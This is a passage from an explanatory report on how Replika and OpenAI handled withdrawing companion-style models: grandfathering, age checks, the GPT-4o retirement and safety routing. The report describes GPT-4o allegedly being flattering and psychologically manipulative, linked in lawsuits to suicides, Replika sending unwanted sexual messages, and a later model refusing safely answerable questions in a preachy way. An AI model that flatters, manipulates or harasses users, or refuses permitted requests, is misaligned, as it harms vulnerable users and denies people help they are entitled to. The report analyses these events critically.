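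Luka's letters to the Garante largely settle the matter in favour of Reuters. On 31 March, the day after the correction, the company told the authority that it had limited sexual conversations and other adult content to users active on 1 February and made them unavailable to new users. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) summarises that letter and another from May, in which Luka again said it had disabled sexually explicit content "for new users". Luka was then asking the authority to lift its order, so if it had removed erotic content for everyone, it had a strong reason to say so.

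Kuyda may have meant that Luka would not develop or promote erotic content, even though the old version could still produce it. But many readers of the corrected article would have concluded that existing users could no longer have erotic conversations, although Butterworth's experience shows that they still could.

The letters also leave some doubt about who qualified. Kuyda's public offer covered everyone who signed up before 1 February, but the letter of 31 March referred to users active on that date. Someone who joined in 2021 but had stopped using the app by then would be in the first group but not the second.

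Italy was another exception. In June, Luka told the Garante that it would block sexual conversations for users in Italy when it reopened there. It proposed a free version and a paid one with romantic but not sexual content. The commitment made no exception for older accounts.

### What grandfathering solved and left open

Grandfathering dealt well with existing customers' complaints. Some had paid for a product that Luka advertised as erotic, and others had spent years building a relationship they assumed would continue. They could now return to that product or keep the filtered Replika. Grandfathering also limited the problem in future, since new customers would join under the new rules and the group with older expectations could only shrink.

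The cut-off did much less about age, because the date people open an account does not show how old they are. It also favoured the accounts that Luka had checked least. The Garante later found that on 2 February 2023 Luka had no age verification, either at registration or during use. The old version could therefore be available to a 15-year-old who had joined in January but not to a 40-year-old who joined in March. Luka then added an age gate that asked for a date of birth, but put it on the registration pages, which existing users had already passed.

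Luka disputed part of this, telling the Garante that its mobile app had blocked under-18s even before the order and that all adult content was behind a paywall. Having to pay probably kept some children out. But the complaints about sexual messages in the free version suggest that the paywall did not cover all adult content, and the Garante did not accept that an effective age check had existed.

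It was also unclear whether the January models, which came from the period when users were complaining of harassment, were safe for existing adult users. People who had disliked the behaviour could stay with the newer version, so the larger concern was for those who went back because they were strongly attached. If unfiltered conversation was too risky for new customers, Luka needed a reason to think it was acceptable for people who already relied on it.

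The best reason for exempting existing users is that taking a companion away can harm people in a way that never offering one would not. Studies of grief among Replika users give this argument some support. On this view, Luka could reasonably leave existing relationships alone while preventing new ones of the same kind. But the harm of withdrawal does not show that erotic roleplay was safe for the people who kept it. They would still have needed protection from unwanted sexual messages and some way to get help if their reliance became harmful.

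Keeping an old version also creates a lasting obligation. Soon after getting Lily Rose back, Butterworth began to worry that she would become "an obsolete model, forgotten by the developers". In August 2025 Kuyda said that Replika was still running a small model from 2020 for users who refused to switch, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). She said the biggest revolts had followed the biggest model changes, even when the new model was plainly more capable, and she thought a company might never be able to retire an older model completely.

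### Blush and the Italian fine

In her March announcement, Kuyda also promised a separate app for romantic relationships, which Luka would develop with relationship experts and psychologists. Kahn (2023) reported in *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts* that the company had launched the app, Blush, by July. Fortune (2024) later described Blush as the platform to which Luka had moved Replika's romantic functions. A separate app lets new customers know what they are choosing, but it would have been little use to someone who wanted one particular Replika back.

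The dispute did no obvious lasting damage to Luka's business. By its own count, the company had 250,000 paying subscribers in March 2023 and 500,000 in July. Interest in AI was growing quickly that year, so these figures don't show whether the filter or the restoration helped.

Italy conditionally suspended its restriction on 22 June 2023. Luka had to show users in Italy an updated privacy policy, put an age gate on every registration page, and stop rejected minors from immediately trying another date of birth. It also had to submit a plan for keeping out under-18s and let users report inappropriate replies.

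On 10 April 2025 the Garante decided that Luka had broken European data protection law, and in May it announced a €5 million fine. According to the Garante's press release on the case, *AI*, as of 2 February 2023 Luka had not identified legal grounds for its uses of personal data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no age checks. The fine was for these failings, not for allowing adults to have erotic conversations or for how Luka removed them.

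The Garante also tested the age checks that Luka had added since 2023 and found them easy to evade. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the real one and keep using the app. People who failed the age check had to wait 24 hours before trying again, but they could avoid the wait by using a private browser window and a different email address, even a fictitious one. During a conversation, the system asked users to confirm their age only if they unambiguously said they were under 18. Luka still had no dependable way to tell which users were adults more than two years after it had offered the older version to existing users.

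In October 2025, Kuyda told Rödder that the case "has been resolved" and had mainly concerned simple matters such as an age gate (Rödder, *AI Can't Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*, 2026). But the Garante's notices of the decision and the fine refer to a pending appeal.

### Adult content on Replika in 2026

Dmytro Klochko replaced Kuyda as Replika's chief executive in 2025, and she remained an adviser. In the same interview, Kuyda said that Replika restricted pornographic content. Rödder objected that this was true only of the free version and that people paid for intimate relationships. "Yes, like with any big product," Kuyda replied, adding that if it helped someone feel better, "why not?" She also said that few people used Replika for romance.

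An undated guide for parents from the phone company Vodafone also says that the paid "Romantic Partner" setting can include adult-themed conversations. But RoboRhythms' *My Replika Review After Months of Real Use* reports that new subscribers cannot get intimate features at any price and that only customers from before the 2023 changes still have them. Kuyda's reply is better evidence than this unofficial review, though she was answering a question about intimacy in general. Paying users can probably have some romantic or adult conversations, but it is unclear whether new subscribers can have the explicit roleplay that Luka removed in 2023.

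Replika launched version 2.0 in 2026, which it calls the app's first full rebuild. The announcement, *AI isn't the problem, it just forgot real life* (Klochko, 2026), says the company aims to help people "flourish in real life", with stronger relationships and better health. It does not mention erotic roleplay or whether the January 2023 version was kept after the rebuild.

Replika is still adults-only, but Rödder found that new users had to state their age but did not have to prove it. Kuyda rejected requiring identity documents. She said most users were over 30 and did not want Luka to hold a government ID alongside their most sensitive conversations. Her objection has some merit, because a leak could connect a real name to years of intimate messages, but it does not explain why the weaker checks were so easy to get round in 2025.

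Apple is now tightening its age-rating rules for apps with AI companions. In 2023, Luka pointed to Replika's App Store rating of 17+, then the highest Apple offered. Since 16 November 2026, Apple has asked developers whether their apps enable sexual or romantic content with an AI companion, and it will give those that do a minimum rating of 18+. *Apple to Place Stricter Age Restrictions on Dating Apps* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that every developer must answer by 12 January 2027. The rule covers romance as well as sex, so the romantic but non-sexual version that Luka proposed for Italy would get the same rating as an explicit one. The rating doesn't automatically keep teenagers out, but parents can use it to block the app through Apple's parental controls.

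## Withdrawing a model: GPT-4o in August 2025 and February 2026

Like Luka, OpenAI backed down after users protested, restoring GPT-4o in August 2025. It withdrew the model again six months later, in February 2026, and did not reverse that decision despite another campaign.

### The week GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and said it would remove at least eight older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, until then the default for most people. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, noted that there was no transition period. An account lost the old models as soon as it received GPT-5, and its existing conversations continued with the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. Developers could still use GPT-4o through the API, which lets other software send requests to OpenAI's models.

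OpenAI also wanted to remove the model picker, a menu that made people choose between models such as GPT-4o and o3. Willison agreed that the menu was bad design, but thought automatic selection would make replies less predictable.

Complaints filled ChatGPT's Reddit forum almost immediately. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped with anxiety and depression. Al Jazeera's *Women with AI ‘boyfriends’ mourn lost love after ‘cold’ ChatGPT upgrade* reports similar distress on r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum that then had about 17,000 members. Other people had lost a way of working. On OpenAI's forum, the opening post of *OpenAI is taking GPT-4o away from me despite promising they wouldn't* asked for the model as an option for subscribers, even under a label such as "4o Classic".

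Some of the anger on the first day was about a technical fault. In an X post reproduced by Willison (2025), Sam Altman said the system that chose between GPT-5's modes was broken for part of Thursday, which made the model seem "way dumber" than it was.

OpenAI changed course within about a day. Shortly before noon in California on Friday 8 August, Altman wrote on Reddit, "ok, we hear you all on 4o". He said the model would return for subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, and that OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". GPT-4o reappeared over the weekend, but Thurrott's *ChatGPT’s Model Picker Brings Back 4o Model Alongside New GPT-5 Controls* reports that subscribers first had to turn on the "show legacy models" setting.

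That weekend Altman also wrote on X that users' attachment to particular models was "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology, and that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on "in their workflows" had been a mistake. He added that most users could tell reality from role-play but a small percentage could not, and that OpenAI did not want its AI to reinforce delusions in someone in a fragile mental state. The apology was narrower than many users took it to be, because Altman regretted the suddenness of the withdrawal but did not say that OpenAI ought to preserve a model because somebody loved it.

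On 12 August, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the main menu for every paid plan. According to VentureBeat, these ranged from Plus to the $200-a-month Pro and included business and university plans. "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice," Altman wrote. Free users did not get the model back. One complained on OpenAI's forum that it would have been fine for access to be limited, "but not completely removed".

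Altman did not explain in these posts why GPT-4o was for paying customers only. He said another old model, GPT-4.5, was restricted to Pro because it "costs a lot of GPUs", the chips that run the models, and cost may also explain the restriction on GPT-4o. If OpenAI had mainly wanted to spare people a painful loss, it would have had as much reason to give access to free users as to subscribers. A paywall also doesn't separate people who can use a very warm chatbot safely from people who can't.

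OpenAI also planned a new personality for GPT-5, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4o and older LLMs restored for paid ChatGPT users*. On 15 August, the company made GPT-5 warmer, with small touches of encouragement in its replies.

The evening before, Altman had dinner with reporters. "I think we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout," he said, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. OpenAI had assumed nearly everyone would welcome a better model, and had not considered the parasocial relationships (one-sided emotional bonds) some people had formed with GPT-4o. He thought these people were "a very small percentage" of users. When a reporter asked if he had felt any grief himself, he said, "I had not an ounce of that."

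Safety concerns probably don't explain why OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o so abruptly in August, although The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* presents the withdrawal as a response to reports of psychosis among users. The week before GPT-5's launch, OpenAI had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and this may have made it more willing to withdraw the model. But a company that thought users' safety required the withdrawal would have been unlikely to agree to reverse it in a day, with no new check on who could use the model.

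### What OpenAI promised afterwards

Altman's assurance of "plenty of notice" was one of several. In August Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told The Verge that if OpenAI ever retired GPT-4o, it would want to give people "a heads up on when and how that's gonna happen". In the copy of the interview on techyes, he compared this to the notice that developers and business customers already received.

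Relations worsened in September, when users found that safety routing was sending some of their GPT-4o messages to another model. At a livestreamed Q&A on 28 October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said that "some users really love" the model but that it was "causing some users harm that they really didn't want". The Decoder reports that he promised to keep it available to paying adults. A press release from the #keep4o campaign (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI had "no plans to sunset 4o".

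This promise may also have been conditional. Coconote's *OpenAI Organizational and Research Vision* (2025), a set of automatically generated notes on the session, records that OpenAI did not intend to retire favoured models without superior replacements. The notes are weak evidence of Altman's exact words. If they are roughly right, he and his audience could have understood the promise differently, because OpenAI would judge a replacement by its quality and many users wanted one particular companion.

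Three weeks later, on 18 November, OpenAI told developers that in February it would shut down chatgpt-4o-latest, a version of the model built for chat. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that this affected only the API and that there was no schedule for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Ten weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

The campaign's press release accuses OpenAI of deliberately misleading subscribers so that they would keep paying over the holidays. The timing is awkward for OpenAI but doesn't prove deliberate deception, because "no plans" and "no schedule" describe only the present, and the company could have changed its plans within ten weeks. Still, a subscriber who heard both statements had good reason to expect the model to remain available past mid-February.

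Remarks by staff made the assurances harder to believe. In November, the OpenAI employee known as roon had written that he hoped GPT-4o would die soon. He later apologised for the phrasing but stood by his argument that the model's tendency to mirror people's emotions was unsafe and that the campaign to save it was a sign of the problem. This argument is hard for users to answer because any defence of the model counts as further evidence against it.

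Later jokes contained less of an argument. According to #keep4o, an employee publicly invited people to a "4o Funeral Celebration" on a San Francisco beach on the day of the final retirement. In February roon posted a parody in which a heckler begs to keep the model. When someone warned against provoking the campaigners, he replied that he loved "kicking the hornets nest". These were personal posts, not company policy, but grieving customers had few other signs of how people at OpenAI regarded them.

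### The retirement of February 2026

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, together with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini. In a separate explanation for GPT-4o, it said that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move their work to a new model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. It said their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users could now pick a base style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. It also cited low use and a wish to concentrate on more popular models.

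This account presented the August restoration as a transition period, but Altman had not described it that way at the time. He had said how long it lasted would depend on usage, so users had no end date to prepare for.

The personality settings addressed part of the complaint by letting users who disliked GPT-5's flat tone change it without going back to an old model. But Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that users blamed their dissatisfaction with GPT-5.2 partly on its added guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had with GPT-4o. A warmth setting could not restore that relationship if OpenAI had designed the new model to avoid it. OpenAI had already heard similar criticism when it invited questions on Reddit about GPT-5.1 and its new chat styles. The session drew more than 1,200 comments,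 mostly hostile, and staff replied to only a small fraction, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI gave individual ChatGPT subscribers 15 days' notice, but gave developers 91 days before it shut down chatgpt-4o-latest. Turley had presented the API as the standard for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its list of API retirements, now sets a minimum of six months' notice for most models and three for specialised versions. OpenAI may retire only preview models with as little as two weeks' notice, about what ChatGPT subscribers received. It advises businesses not to depend on preview models.

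Organisations on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o inside custom GPTs until 3 April, seven weeks longer than other users. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that a user or organisation has set up with its own instructions and files. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* does not give a reason for the extension. An organisation may need time to test a tool that many employees use, which is a fair reason to delay. People who had built a daily routine around a companion also had to adjust, but they did not get an equivalent extension.

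The campaign revived quickly. Users planned demonstrations at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities for 4, 6, 11 and 12 February, according to PiunikaWeb. On 6 February Altman appeared on the live podcast TBPN, where a host told him that thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Altman said that relationships with chatbots were something "we got to worry about more", but did not discuss the retirement. Campaigners took the remark as a slight. Many also thought it cruel of OpenAI to retire the model the day before Valentine's Day, according to a news feature quoted by skybrian.

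In its press release of 10 February, #keep4o demanded that OpenAI restore access to GPT-4o, publish the model and apologise. It threatened a mass cancellation of subscriptions if OpenAI did not comply by the end of 12 February. It described GPT-4o as an aid for disabled and neurodivergent people and cited its own survey of 604 users, who probably included many of the model's strongest supporters. It also alleged that OpenAI had instructed GPT-4o to present the move to a newer model as "positive, safe, and beneficial".

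OpenAI has not confirmed that instruction, but The Decoder, summarising Wall Street Journal reporting, says staff discussed how to announce the retirement in a way that respected users. OpenAI acknowledged in a help document that losing a familiar experience could feel "frustrating or disappointing", especially if it had helped someone through stressful moments. When Quiroz-Gutierrez asked for comment, a spokesperson pointed to the January announcement. GPT-4o left ChatGPT on 13 February as planned.

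### What the 0.1% figure measures

The most disputed part of the announcement was the claim of "only 0.1% of users still choosing GPT‑4o each day". OpenAI did not say exactly which users it had counted or how many people this represented, and outside estimates differ by a factor of eight.

Quiroz-Gutierrez put the number of GPT-4o users at about 100,000, which is 0.1% of an estimated 100 million daily users. TechRadar's *I’m losing one of the most important people in my life* put it at about 800,000, which is 0.1% of more than 800 million weekly users. The second calculation applies a daily share to a weekly total, which includes people who did not use ChatGPT on a given day and so could not have chosen GPT-4o that day. It is right only if OpenAI divided each day's GPT-4o users by all its weekly users, which is possible but would be an odd way to measure daily use.

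The lower estimate is also flawed, because its figure of 100 million daily users is too low. If 800 million people use ChatGPT in a week, each of them uses it on at least one day, so the daily average must be at least 800 million ÷ 7, or about 114 million users. The average would reach 800 million only if all of them used it every day. If OpenAI meant 0.1% of each day's users, between about 114,000 and 800,000 people chose GPT-4o on an average day, and the top of that range is very unlikely.

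The number of people who depended on the model could still have been larger than the daily count, because different people may have chosen it on different days. The number who chose it at least once in a week could be anywhere from one to seven times the daily count.

The campaign objected mainly to the total OpenAI used to calculate its percentage. That total appears to include free users, who make up most of ChatGPT's users and had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August. If 5% of a day's users were subscribers, the same number of people would be 0.1% of all users but 2% of those who could choose the model. That is still a small minority, but it better reflects how subscribers behaved.

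It also casts doubt on some of the campaign's evidence. PiunikaWeb cites an October 2025 report that 47% of paying users subscribed mainly for GPT-4o. Even if many of them had changed their minds by January, that share is hard to reconcile with a figure near 2%. The report probably overrepresented the model's fans.

GPT-4o's place in the menu also affected how much it was used. Subscribers had to select it instead of the default, and in company and university workspaces it appeared only if an administrator had switched on older models, according to OpenAI's help page. People rarely change a default. Willison (2025) quoted figures from Altman showing that before GPT-5's launch only 7% of Plus users used a reasoning model on a given day, although all of them could pick one. The share rose to 24% once GPT-5 began choosing for them. Low use of an option is therefore weak evidence that people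 wouldn't benefit from it. This applies less to GPT-4o's most devoted users, who knew where to find it, than to those who mildly preferred it.

Safety routing may have lowered the number further by giving users less reason to choose GPT-4o, as the campaign argued, but OpenAI has not said how it counted users whose messages it routed to another model.

The statistic supports OpenAI's claim that few people still chose GPT-4o, and it is relevant to the cost of maintaining the model. But it is a poor measure of how much those people would lose, because as casual users moved to newer models, the remaining users were increasingly those with the strongest reasons to stay.

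### Why the second protest failed

Several things had changed between the two withdrawals. OpenAI cited some of them, and others are explanations that reporters or campaigners have offered.

| What changed | August 2025 | February 2026 | Did OpenAI give it as a reason for retirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement's personality | Many users found GPT-5 cold | Adjustable styles, warmth and enthusiasm | Yes |
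| Use of GPT-4o | Default for most users | Chosen by 0.1% of users each day | Yes |
| Notice | None | 15 days | No, though it had promised notice |
| Difficulty of containing harm | OpenAI had admitted some failures | Officials discussed it privately, according to the Wall Street Journal | No |
| Lawsuits | Parents of a 16-year-old sued on 26 August, after the restoration | A judge had ordered 13 suits consolidated | No; an inference from the timing |

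The protest probably weakened mainly because fewer people were using GPT-4o. In August OpenAI had taken away the default model from most of its users at once, and people who cared only about work or usage limits complained alongside those who had lost a companion. By February, most had stopped using the model. If every remaining GPT-4o user had a $20 Plus subscription and cancelled it, OpenAI would have lost about $2.3 million to $16 million a month, based on the range above. That would be a significant sum, but by the October livestream the company had committed to spending more than $1.4 trillion on computing over several years.

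Giving two weeks' notice helped OpenAI less than it might have. Users could no longer complain that they had woken up to find the model gone, but two weeks was so far from most people's idea of "plenty" that the short notice became another complaint.

OpenAI's legal position had changed. On 6 November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs alleged that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was excessively flattering and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was studying the complaints, according to 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIがGPT-4oの迎合性への社内警告を無視して早期公開し自殺や妄想を招いたとして7件の訴訟を起こされた*, an entry in a Japanese archive of technology companies' conduct. In early February 2026, a California judge decided to consolidate 13 suits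 against the company, including cases of attempted suicide, mental breakdown and at least one killing of another person.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire “Reckless” Model Linked to Deaths*, put the retirement in the context of the lawsuits. The connection is plausible, since keeping GPT-4o available could have brought new claims each month and made it harder to argue that OpenAI took the alleged risks seriously. But the timing alone doesn't establish a motive. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to The Decoder's summary, that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer alternatives. This is stronger evidence that the company was concerned about harm, though not necessarily about lawsuits.

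If those officials were right, OpenAI left an important reason out of its public explanation. It may have done so for legal reasons, because saying that GPT-4o was too dangerous to keep would have helped the people suing it. The omission also weakened its case with users. OpenAI's policy for developers allows shorter notice where safety requires it, so a safety reason could have justified the 15 days. Low use and better successors were not urgent reasons, so they could not justify such short notice.

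The timing suggests that the retirement was not an emergency safety measure. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for three months after the November suits and left it in organisations' custom GPTs until April. The later date for organisations is still compatible with some concern about harm, since employees using a workplace tool are perhaps less at risk than people who confide in a chatbot. Most likely, OpenAI had both product and safety reasons to retire the model, and by January it had much less to gain from keeping it than it had in August.

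### GPT-4o outside ChatGPT

Quiroz-Gutierrez found users trying to build their own versions of GPT-4o through the API, where OpenAI has since been removing the model in stages.

| Where GPT-4o was available | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individual plans | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| Custom GPTs on Business, Enterprise and Edu plans | 3 April 2026 | About nine weeks from the January announcement |
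| API, first version, dated 13 May 2024 | 23 October 2026 | Six months |
| API, main GPT-4o model | 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | At least twelve weeks |

Batista (2026) confirmed in *Fim de uma era* that the October shutdown went ahead. The January date comes from Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). It had not changed by 4 December, when the site published *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

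OpenAI has also retired GPT-5.1, one of the models it offered as a substitute. In January the company said GPT-5.1 drew on what it had learned from GPT-4o's users, but it removed the model from ChatGPT on 11 March, four months after launch. Users who had taken OpenAI's advice and grown used to GPT-5.1 had to change again within weeks. OpenAI gave longer notice for at least one minor model, announcing in March that GPT-5 Thinking mini would stop being selectable in 30 days, twice the notice it had given for GPT-4o.

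The campaign continued in October 2026, eight months after the retirement, and users again asked for GPT-4o when Altman took questions on Reddit. By then some had given up on persuading OpenAI to run the model and wanted its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone with suitable hardware could run it. On 7 October a longtime supporter called BlueBeba proposed that OpenAI publish the weights of retired models as an archive. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, explains that the proposal did not ask for training data, methods or internal tools. BlueBeba compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe, and complained that OpenAI had retired GPT-4o as obsolete while treating it as too valuable ever to release.

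Altman had not ruled the idea out a year earlier. According to Coconote's notes on the October 2025 livestream, OpenAI might release old models as "museum artifacts", though it might prioritize smaller and more useful ones. If OpenAI published GPT-4o, it would no longer have to pay to run the model, and users would no longer depend on the company's decisions. But OpenAI could not recall the copies, repair a fault in them or add protection for someone in crisis. If its officials did find the model's harms hard to contain on the company's own servers, they would have much less chance of containing them on other people's.

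## Changing the reply mid-conversation: safety routing and inserted reminders

From September 2025, during GPT-4o's last months in ChatGPT, OpenAI's safety routing sent some messages from subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o to another model. Subscribers could not turn the routing off. OpenAI had announced the plan a week after the parents of a 16-year-old sued the company. heise online's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* linked the safeguard to claims that ChatGPT had helped a teenager towards suicide, including by offering to help write a suicide note.

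### How a message changes models

GPT-5 came with a router, software that chooses which model answers each message. It normally sends simple questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI trains it partly on which replies users prefer and when they switch models themselves. Safety routing also switches models, but it does so when OpenAI's system detects signs of a sensitive topic. The system decides separately for each message, so the original model may write the next reply.

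Imagine a subscriber called Dana who has picked GPT-4o and is planning her birthday dinner. She asks for a menu and gets a chatty, enthusiastic list. Then she mentions that this is her first birthday since her father died and that she doesn't much feel like celebrating. The system treats this message as sensitive and sends it to GPT-5, which replies kindly but more formally and suggests talking to a friend or a grief counsellor. When she then asks about dessert, GPT-4o answers as cheerfully as before. Dana hasn't changed any settings, so to her it seems that the same assistant turned stiff for one reply.

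If Dana suspects a switch, she can ask ChatGPT which model it is using. But Nick Turley promised only that ChatGPT would name the "active" model, without saying whether that meant the model answering her question or the one that wrote the earlier reply. If she asks after the dessert message, ChatGPT could truthfully answer "GPT-4o" even if a different model wrote the reply she is wondering about.

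Reply labels may have given some users another clue. The opening post of *GPT‑5 Used Despite Selecting GPT‑4o*, a complaint on OpenAI's forum, describes replies labelled "GPT-5 used" in conversations set to GPT-4o. The user couldn't tell whether OpenAI had switched the model or mislabelled the replies, and the label may have had nothing to do with safety. Even if it did mark safety routing, it appeared too late for the user to refuse the switch.

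### From "acute distress" to "emotional topics"

OpenAI described safety routing in three different ways within about a month.

| Date | Messages affected | Model that takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 2 September 2025 | "Some sensitive conversations", for example those with signs of acute distress | A reasoning model such as GPT-5 Thinking |
| Late September 2025 | Conversations that touch on "sensitive and emotional topics" | A reasoning model, or a GPT-5 model designed for these topics |
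| 3 October 2025 | Sensitive parts of conversations, for example those with signs of acute distress | GPT-5 Instant, a fast model |

The second description came from Turley, whose full statement Willison (2025) reproduced. He said OpenAI had "started testing" the system and had seen the strong reactions to GPT-4o's replies. The Decoder reported that users had by then traced some replies to a model called "gpt-5-chat-safety", a name that did not appear in OpenAI's announcement. It also noted that Turley's wording covered far more than moments of acute distress. A user could raise an emotional topic, such as a wedding or a sick cat, without being in the danger that acute distress may involve.

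The most detailed evidence of what triggered the switch comes from *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* (Lex, 2025), in which a user who goes by Lex examined 48 exchanges with GPT-5, using technical data that recorded which model had answered. Lex had named the assistant Nexus. The request "Distil that last reply for me" stayed with the chosen model, but "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me" went to the safety model. The safety model also received a question about how the views of Nexus and "the language model" might differ, and a mildly affectionate remark with no sign of distress.

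These examples make it unlikely that the router reacted only to people in crisis, but they don't establish what triggered it. The two requests to distil a reply differed in both the praise and the name, and earlier messages could also have affected the result. Lex tested one account, used another company's AI model to sort the data, and was arguing against OpenAI throughout. The sample also can't show how often other people were routed.

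Lex and many others saw a broken promise. OpenAI had said the system was for acute distress, then applied it to ordinary affection without announcing a start date. On 16 September, between the two statements, Sam Altman had also written that OpenAI should treat adult users like adults and allow flirtatious talk if they asked for it. About six weeks after OpenAI returned GPT-4o to the main menu, subscribers learned that choosing it no longer guaranteed a reply from that model.

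The charge is only partly fair. OpenAI disclosed in its announcement that the system would override the user's choice of model, so it was wrong to call the router a complete secret. The company also presented acute distress as an example of a sensitive conversation, not as the only kind. But it did not publish a fuller list, and a company that mentions only the most extreme example should expect readers to assume the other cases are similar.

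OpenAI's reason for the switch also changed. In its first announcement, it said that reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate. A month later, it said that an update had made GPT-5 Instant just as good at these questions, so people could get a suitable reply faster. In its note on that update, OpenAI said routing would apply when someone had selected GPT-5's automatic mode or "a non-reasoning model". GPT-4o was a non-reasoning model, so its users were still subject to routing.

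### What users objected to

Many of the complaints came from paying users. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield quoted one who complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater", meaning that it no longer controlled anything. Nield compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house with no children.

Subscribers were angry that safety routing switched them to another model after they had selected GPT-4o. Turley had compared the routing to the way ChatGPT already passed difficult questions to a reasoning model, but the comparison misses their objection, because users who leave ChatGPT on automatic have asked it to choose the model.

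A subscriber who posted *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?* on OpenAI's forum wanted an opt-out or a way to lock a conversation to one model. OpenAI's support staff had said the changes were part of a safety routing test, but the subscriber still suspected a bug, partly because ChatGPT had declined to comment on their appearance in a photo. When a company doesn't show which replies it has rerouted, users will blame the router for unrelated faults and may tolerate real routing errors because they look like ordinary faults.

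Others objected to what the switch implied about them. Lex argued that by justifying the system with acute distress, OpenAI labelled everyone it rerouted as a possible crisis case. According to The Decoder, neurodivergent users and people under stress told OpenAI that they had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts or get through the day, but now got overcautious replies to neutral statements. One user accused the company of discriminating against mentally ill and neurodivergent customers by denying them a service they had paid for. These objections are serious because they come from some of the people the safeguard is supposed to help.

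Turley's statement did not answer the request for an opt-out. One reason to refuse it is that the people most attached to GPT-4o would be among the first to opt out, and some of them may be the people OpenAI is most worried about. That reason is much stronger for a narrow emergency system than for one that reacts to any emotional subject.

### Errors and intended effects

A safety router will inevitably reroute some messages wrongly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains that a system looking for something rare must accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI was discussing how it measures dangerous conversations, but the same tradeoff applies to a router.

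Even a good detector would reroute mostly people who are in no danger. That October, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thinking. OpenAI has not published the router's error rates, but suppose a detector catches 90% of these messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, it would catch 450 of the 500 real cases and flag nearly 10,000 harmless messages, or about 22 false alarms for every correct one.

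OpenAI could reasonably accept some false alarms, since missing a suicidal message may lead to a death, while a false alarm may give one user a slightly stiff reply. However, false alarms don't affect all users equally. A programmer may never trigger one, whereas a person who mainly talks to ChatGPT about feelings could repeatedly lose the model they chose, in the very conversations they chose it for.

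The router may also have been working as intended when it flagged the messages Lex collected. OpenAI's October post lists emotional reliance on AI as one of three areas the company was working on, alongside self-harm and conditions such as psychosis. If OpenAI wanted a more careful model to answer people who seemed attached to a persona, the router was meant to catch warm remarks to Nexus. The dispute would then be about whether OpenAI should interfere with such relationships, which a more accurate detector would not settle. OpenAI has never said whether affection for a persona is enough to trigger a switch.

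### What changed after the complaints

OpenAI kept safety routing and made few direct concessions about it. The October update changed which model took over but did not change how OpenAI disclosed the switch. OpenAI also did not announce an opt-out.

OpenAI's September announcement set out a plan for the 120 days to 31 December, covering help for people in crisis, easier access to emergency services, links to trusted contacts, and protections for teenagers. OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, the public rules for its models' behavior. In October it extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusion and mania, and added a section discouraging replies that might isolate users or increase their emotional reliance. In December it added principles for under-18s. The 120-day plan did not mention complaints about unwanted interventions, and most of what OpenAI delivered made ChatGPT more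 cautious.

OpenAI went further in changing its default model's tone. On 3 March 2026, 18 days after retiring GPT-4o, it released GPT-5.3 Instant as the new default. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) acknowledged feedback that the previous default, GPT-5.2 Instant, refused questions it could safely answer and sounded "overly cautious or preachy", especially on sensitive topics. It also said the older model could seem "cringe" because it made unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. TechRadar's *We heard your feedback loud and clear* described the release as a response to these complaints.

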